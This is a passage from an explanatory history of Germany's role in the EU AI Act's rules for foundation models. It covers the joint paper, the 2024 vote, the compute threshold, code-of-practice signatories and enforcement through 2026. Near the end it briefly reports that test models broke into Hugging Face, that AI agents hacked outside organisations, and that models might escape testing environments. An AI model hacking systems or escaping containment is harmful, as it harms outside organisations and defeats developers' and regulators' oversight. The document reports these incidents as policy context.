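Several critics attributed the joint paper to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Bareis and Tech Policy Press stated this as fact. The Future of Life Institute was more careful, writing in *Protect the EU AI Act* that the governments were "presumably" protecting the two companies.

There is first-hand evidence that Aleph Alpha lobbied on the rules for foundation models. On 24 October 2023, more than three weeks before the joint paper, it joined the European AI Forum and two other companies, Lengoo and Nyonic, in a statement on the Spanish tiers. The statement does not show that Aleph Alpha asked for the joint paper or contributed to it. Stanford CRFM recorded loud complaints from Mistral about the burden of compliance. Meyer reported that Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and Macron's digital minister until 2022, was leading the company's lobbying. Meyer also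 called the German government an enthusiastic champion of Aleph Alpha. This evidence makes it plausible that the companies influenced the governments, but does not establish how much.

Google lobbied against an elaborate system of tiers, while KIRA, a German centre for AI risks, lobbied to bring general-purpose AI into the law, according to the Bundestag's lobby register.

None of the evidence about Aleph Alpha and Mistral concerns Wissing, and the appeals known to have gone to him came from others. CDU/CSU members sent him two letters proposing innovation-friendly rules, according to their Bundestag motion. Authors' groups pressed him in the opposite direction in November 2023, with an open letter to Scholz, Habeck and Wissing (Netzwerk Autorenrechte's *European cultural communities call for human centric and culture-friendly AI regulation* (2023)). Wissing had already called for a law on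 the use of AI in April, half a year before Aleph Alpha's statement, so the companies may have strengthened his view, but he did not need them to form it.

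## Germany's yes vote and what the final law kept of the joint paper

On 8 December 2023 the EU institutions agreed to put binding duties on developers of foundation models. Wissing took more than seven weeks to accept the result.

Wissing's exact words about a failure of the AI Act are uncertain, because Benkstein only paraphrased them in the digital committee on 13 December and gave no date or place. He presumably meant that a failure would be less dramatic than a bad law. Brantner endorsed the milder view that governments should keep negotiating before they accept something bad. There was little time for that. According to the Bundestag minutes, Meyer-Cabri told the same session that Parliament's last chance to approve the law would come around early April, and that otherwise it would have to wait until after the European elections.

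Wissing was more careful later that afternoon. He promised to follow the process constructively but not uncritically. He said that anyone who speculated about the text too early would soon be accused of wanting to reject the compromise, and that he did not want to reject it.

### The dispute of January 2024

Table.Media reported that by 12 January the FDP's members of the European Parliament had rejected the deal and Germany's vote was uncertain. Their lead negotiator, Svenja Hahn, objected above all to the rules on biometric recognition in public spaces. Foundation models were also still in dispute. Mangin reported in *Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act* that Paris and Berlin wanted to return to general-purpose AI because they feared for their national champions. The FDP therefore had several reasons to resist, and it is hard to tell how much Wissing's own objections in January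 still concerned models.

The KI Bundesverband (2024), the German AI Association, publicly questioned the resistance on 26 January. It had its own complaints about the law, including the definition of AI, and wanted quick corrections if the law passed. But it warned that the law's failure might do more harm, because the elections and the formation of a new Commission could leave companies uncertain for months about using AI in their products. It asked whether a political signal was worth that risk. The warning was awkward for Wissing because it came from the AI companies he wanted to protect.

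Three days later the Chancellery had stepped in because the ministries could not agree, according to Table.Media's *AI Act could fail in the Council* (2024). The Social Democrats and Greens supported the compromise, but the FDP resisted it, particularly in Wissing's ministry.

On 30 January Wissing announced that the wrangling had ended with "an acceptable compromise". He said he had achieved improvements that would spare small and medium-sized businesses disproportionate requirements, but *Germany to approve EU's planned AI act* (Ersen, Rinke and Chambers, 2024) noted that he gave no details. Other reports described the outcome as a defeat for him. *EU countries give crucial nod to first-of-a-kind Artificial Intelligence law* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Wissing was isolated from the coalition partners and had to drop his reservations.

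Blocking the law required at least four countries with more than 35 percent of the EU's population. Germany has almost a fifth of that population, so its yes vote left France with little chance of forming a blocking group. On 2 February the member states approved the law unanimously.

It is difficult to find anything that Wissing won in January. In its summary of the law, the economy ministry (BMWK 2024) credited the government with securing limited duties for model developers and rules on regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test innovations. But on 13 December, Brantner had already listed the sandboxes and the lighter rules for less powerful models as German successes. Neither Wissing nor the lead ministries named a passage that had changed since then.

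Wissing may have obtained promises about how Germany would apply the law. Bloomberg's *Germany to Back EU AI Act as Digital Ministry Drops Opposition* (2024) quoted him as saying the government would use "the maximum scope to avoid double regulation" when implementing it. The lead ministries also promised to work against red tape. That could help small firms, but it did not change the duties on foundation models.

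Buschmann, Wissing's party colleague in the justice ministry, called the day of the vote "a good day for innovation". Wissing was still less enthusiastic after the law came into force in August 2024. He told the German Press Agency that he would have liked more innovation-friendly rules and that start-ups do not want to employ lawyers, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Wissing*. He still considered the law important and wanted reliable AI to become a European brand.

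### The joint paper and the adopted Act

The final law places extra duties on developers of foundation models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises the developers.

| | Joint paper | Adopted AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Model documentation** | Developers publish a model card, with contents guided by best practice | Developers document the model for authorities and for firms building on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
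| **Codes** | A code of conduct takes the place of detailed legal duties | A code of practice offers one way to show compliance with legal duties |
| **Tiers** | None | Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks |
| **Sanctions** | None at first, possible later after repeated breaches | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover |
| **Supervision** | A governance body could check how developers apply the model cards | The AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, order safety measures and have a model withdrawn |

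On 13 December Brantner told the committee that the result on foundation models was very close to what Germany had proposed. Brandl thought that most of the joint paper had not made it into the deal.

Brantner's claim is fairly accurate for models without systemic risk. Parliament had wanted every developer to look for and reduce foreseeable risks, but the final law mainly requires developers of such models to provide information, much as the model card would have. The law also includes a reporting channel similar to the joint paper's. Firms that build on a model can report its developer to the AI Office, which treats these reports confidentially, whereas the three governments had wanted to make suspected breaches public.

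Brandl was more accurate about the most powerful models. The three governments had rejected tiers and initial sanctions, and the law includes both. Brantner told the committee that foundation models faced only transparency duties, but models with systemic risk have other duties too. She also had a reservation about the rules for ordinary models, because the government was critical of the exemption for open-source models.

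When Brandl pressed her, Brantner said the paper had made a very noticeable difference compared with the original positions of Parliament and the Council. The paper may have helped the Spanish presidency resist Parliament's stricter text. But the final law is closer to Spain's October plan, which came before the joint paper, than to the paper itself. The two-tier approach, which the three governments had opposed, spared ordinary developers the heavier duties.

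In November 2023, Wissing wanted standard-setters to regulate AI models, according to Table.Media's *Wissing* (2023). The final law partly resembles this idea. It sets the duties itself, but codes of practice explain them in detail until European standards are ready.

### The threshold of 10²⁵ operations

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate for this number is

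training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a small piece of text, such as a word or part of one. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Suppose two developers each train a model on 15 trillion tokens. The first model has 70 billion parameters, so training takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. The second has 405 billion parameters, takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls in the upper tier. A model trained on this much text reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The smaller model would also reach it if trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

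Brantner told the committee that GPT-4 and Google's Gemini reportedly exceeded the final threshold. The threshold of 10²⁴ that Hacker preferred would also have put both models in the upper tier, while the 10²⁶ that he said Spain had first planned would have left them out.

Critics had already questioned size as a measure of risk. Parsa Marvi, a Social Democrat, pointed out in the committee that the trend was towards smaller models and that lawmakers could have used the time people spend with a model instead. Brantner replied that other criteria, possibly including user numbers, could count too, and that the EU could update the system without another trilogue. That flexibility partly addresses Wissing's worry that rules soon become outdated.

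### Who signed the code of practice

The duties for model developers have applied since 2 August 2025. Three weeks earlier, the Commission published the code of practice, which independent experts drafted. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Developers that refuse to sign the code still have to show by other means that they comply with their duties.

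Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Commission's list now has 21 full signatories, including Anthropic. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and complained of "overreach" in the rest, and that no Chinese developers had signed.

Meta rejected the EU's AI Code of Practice altogether. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the law. Wissing had made similar complaints about the law itself. The AI Act's duties still apply to Meta, whereas it could have opted out of a purely voluntary system.

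### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. This grace period was somewhat like the observation period in the joint paper, but the date it would end was known in advance. During that year the AI Office held technical talks with developers, and most developers of the most advanced models signed the code and began to apply it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026).

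But cooperation had limits. In May 2026 OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, while a Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure access to Anthropic's Mythos, which had raised fears about cyberattacks, "if needed" once its powers began (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models in a test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

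The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received the requests.

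The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. By late November it had apparently not gone further. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that an open letter to EU leaders was still urging the Commission to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. There is no sign so far of a fine or a forced withdrawal under the model rules.

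The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the AI Act, which may not cover models that escape from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the safety duties apply once a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal research model it had never released. In December 2023 Brantner had called it extremely important that the law left out research and development. Germany wanted this exclusion to protect innovation, but it may make it harder to hold developers responsible for what their models do before release.

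### The delays and the fear that developers would leave

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. The rules for high-risk applications will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The dates for the duties on foundation models did not change, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

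Wissing had wanted binding law to concentrate on applications, but for now the EU is doing almost the opposite. It already enforces bans on certain uses and some transparency duties for applications, while the main safety duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. In the earlier example of the triage assistant, the model's developer already has duties under the AI Act, but most duties of the small firm that built the assistant will not apply for at least another year.

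The first year of the model rules does little to support Wissing's fear that developers would leave. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European companies that critics had linked to the joint paper, both signed the code in full. Most large American developers also signed. Meta refused, but refusing the code is different from leaving the European market. The requests of August 2026 suggest that developers from three continents still fell under the European rules a year after the duties began.

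However, this evidence is mostly about where companies sell their models, and Wissing was also worried about where they develop them. A company's signature on the code is no indication of where it will build its next research centre, and no list of departures would include a founder who chose California over Berlin because of the AI Act. Companies have also faced the threat of fines for only four months.
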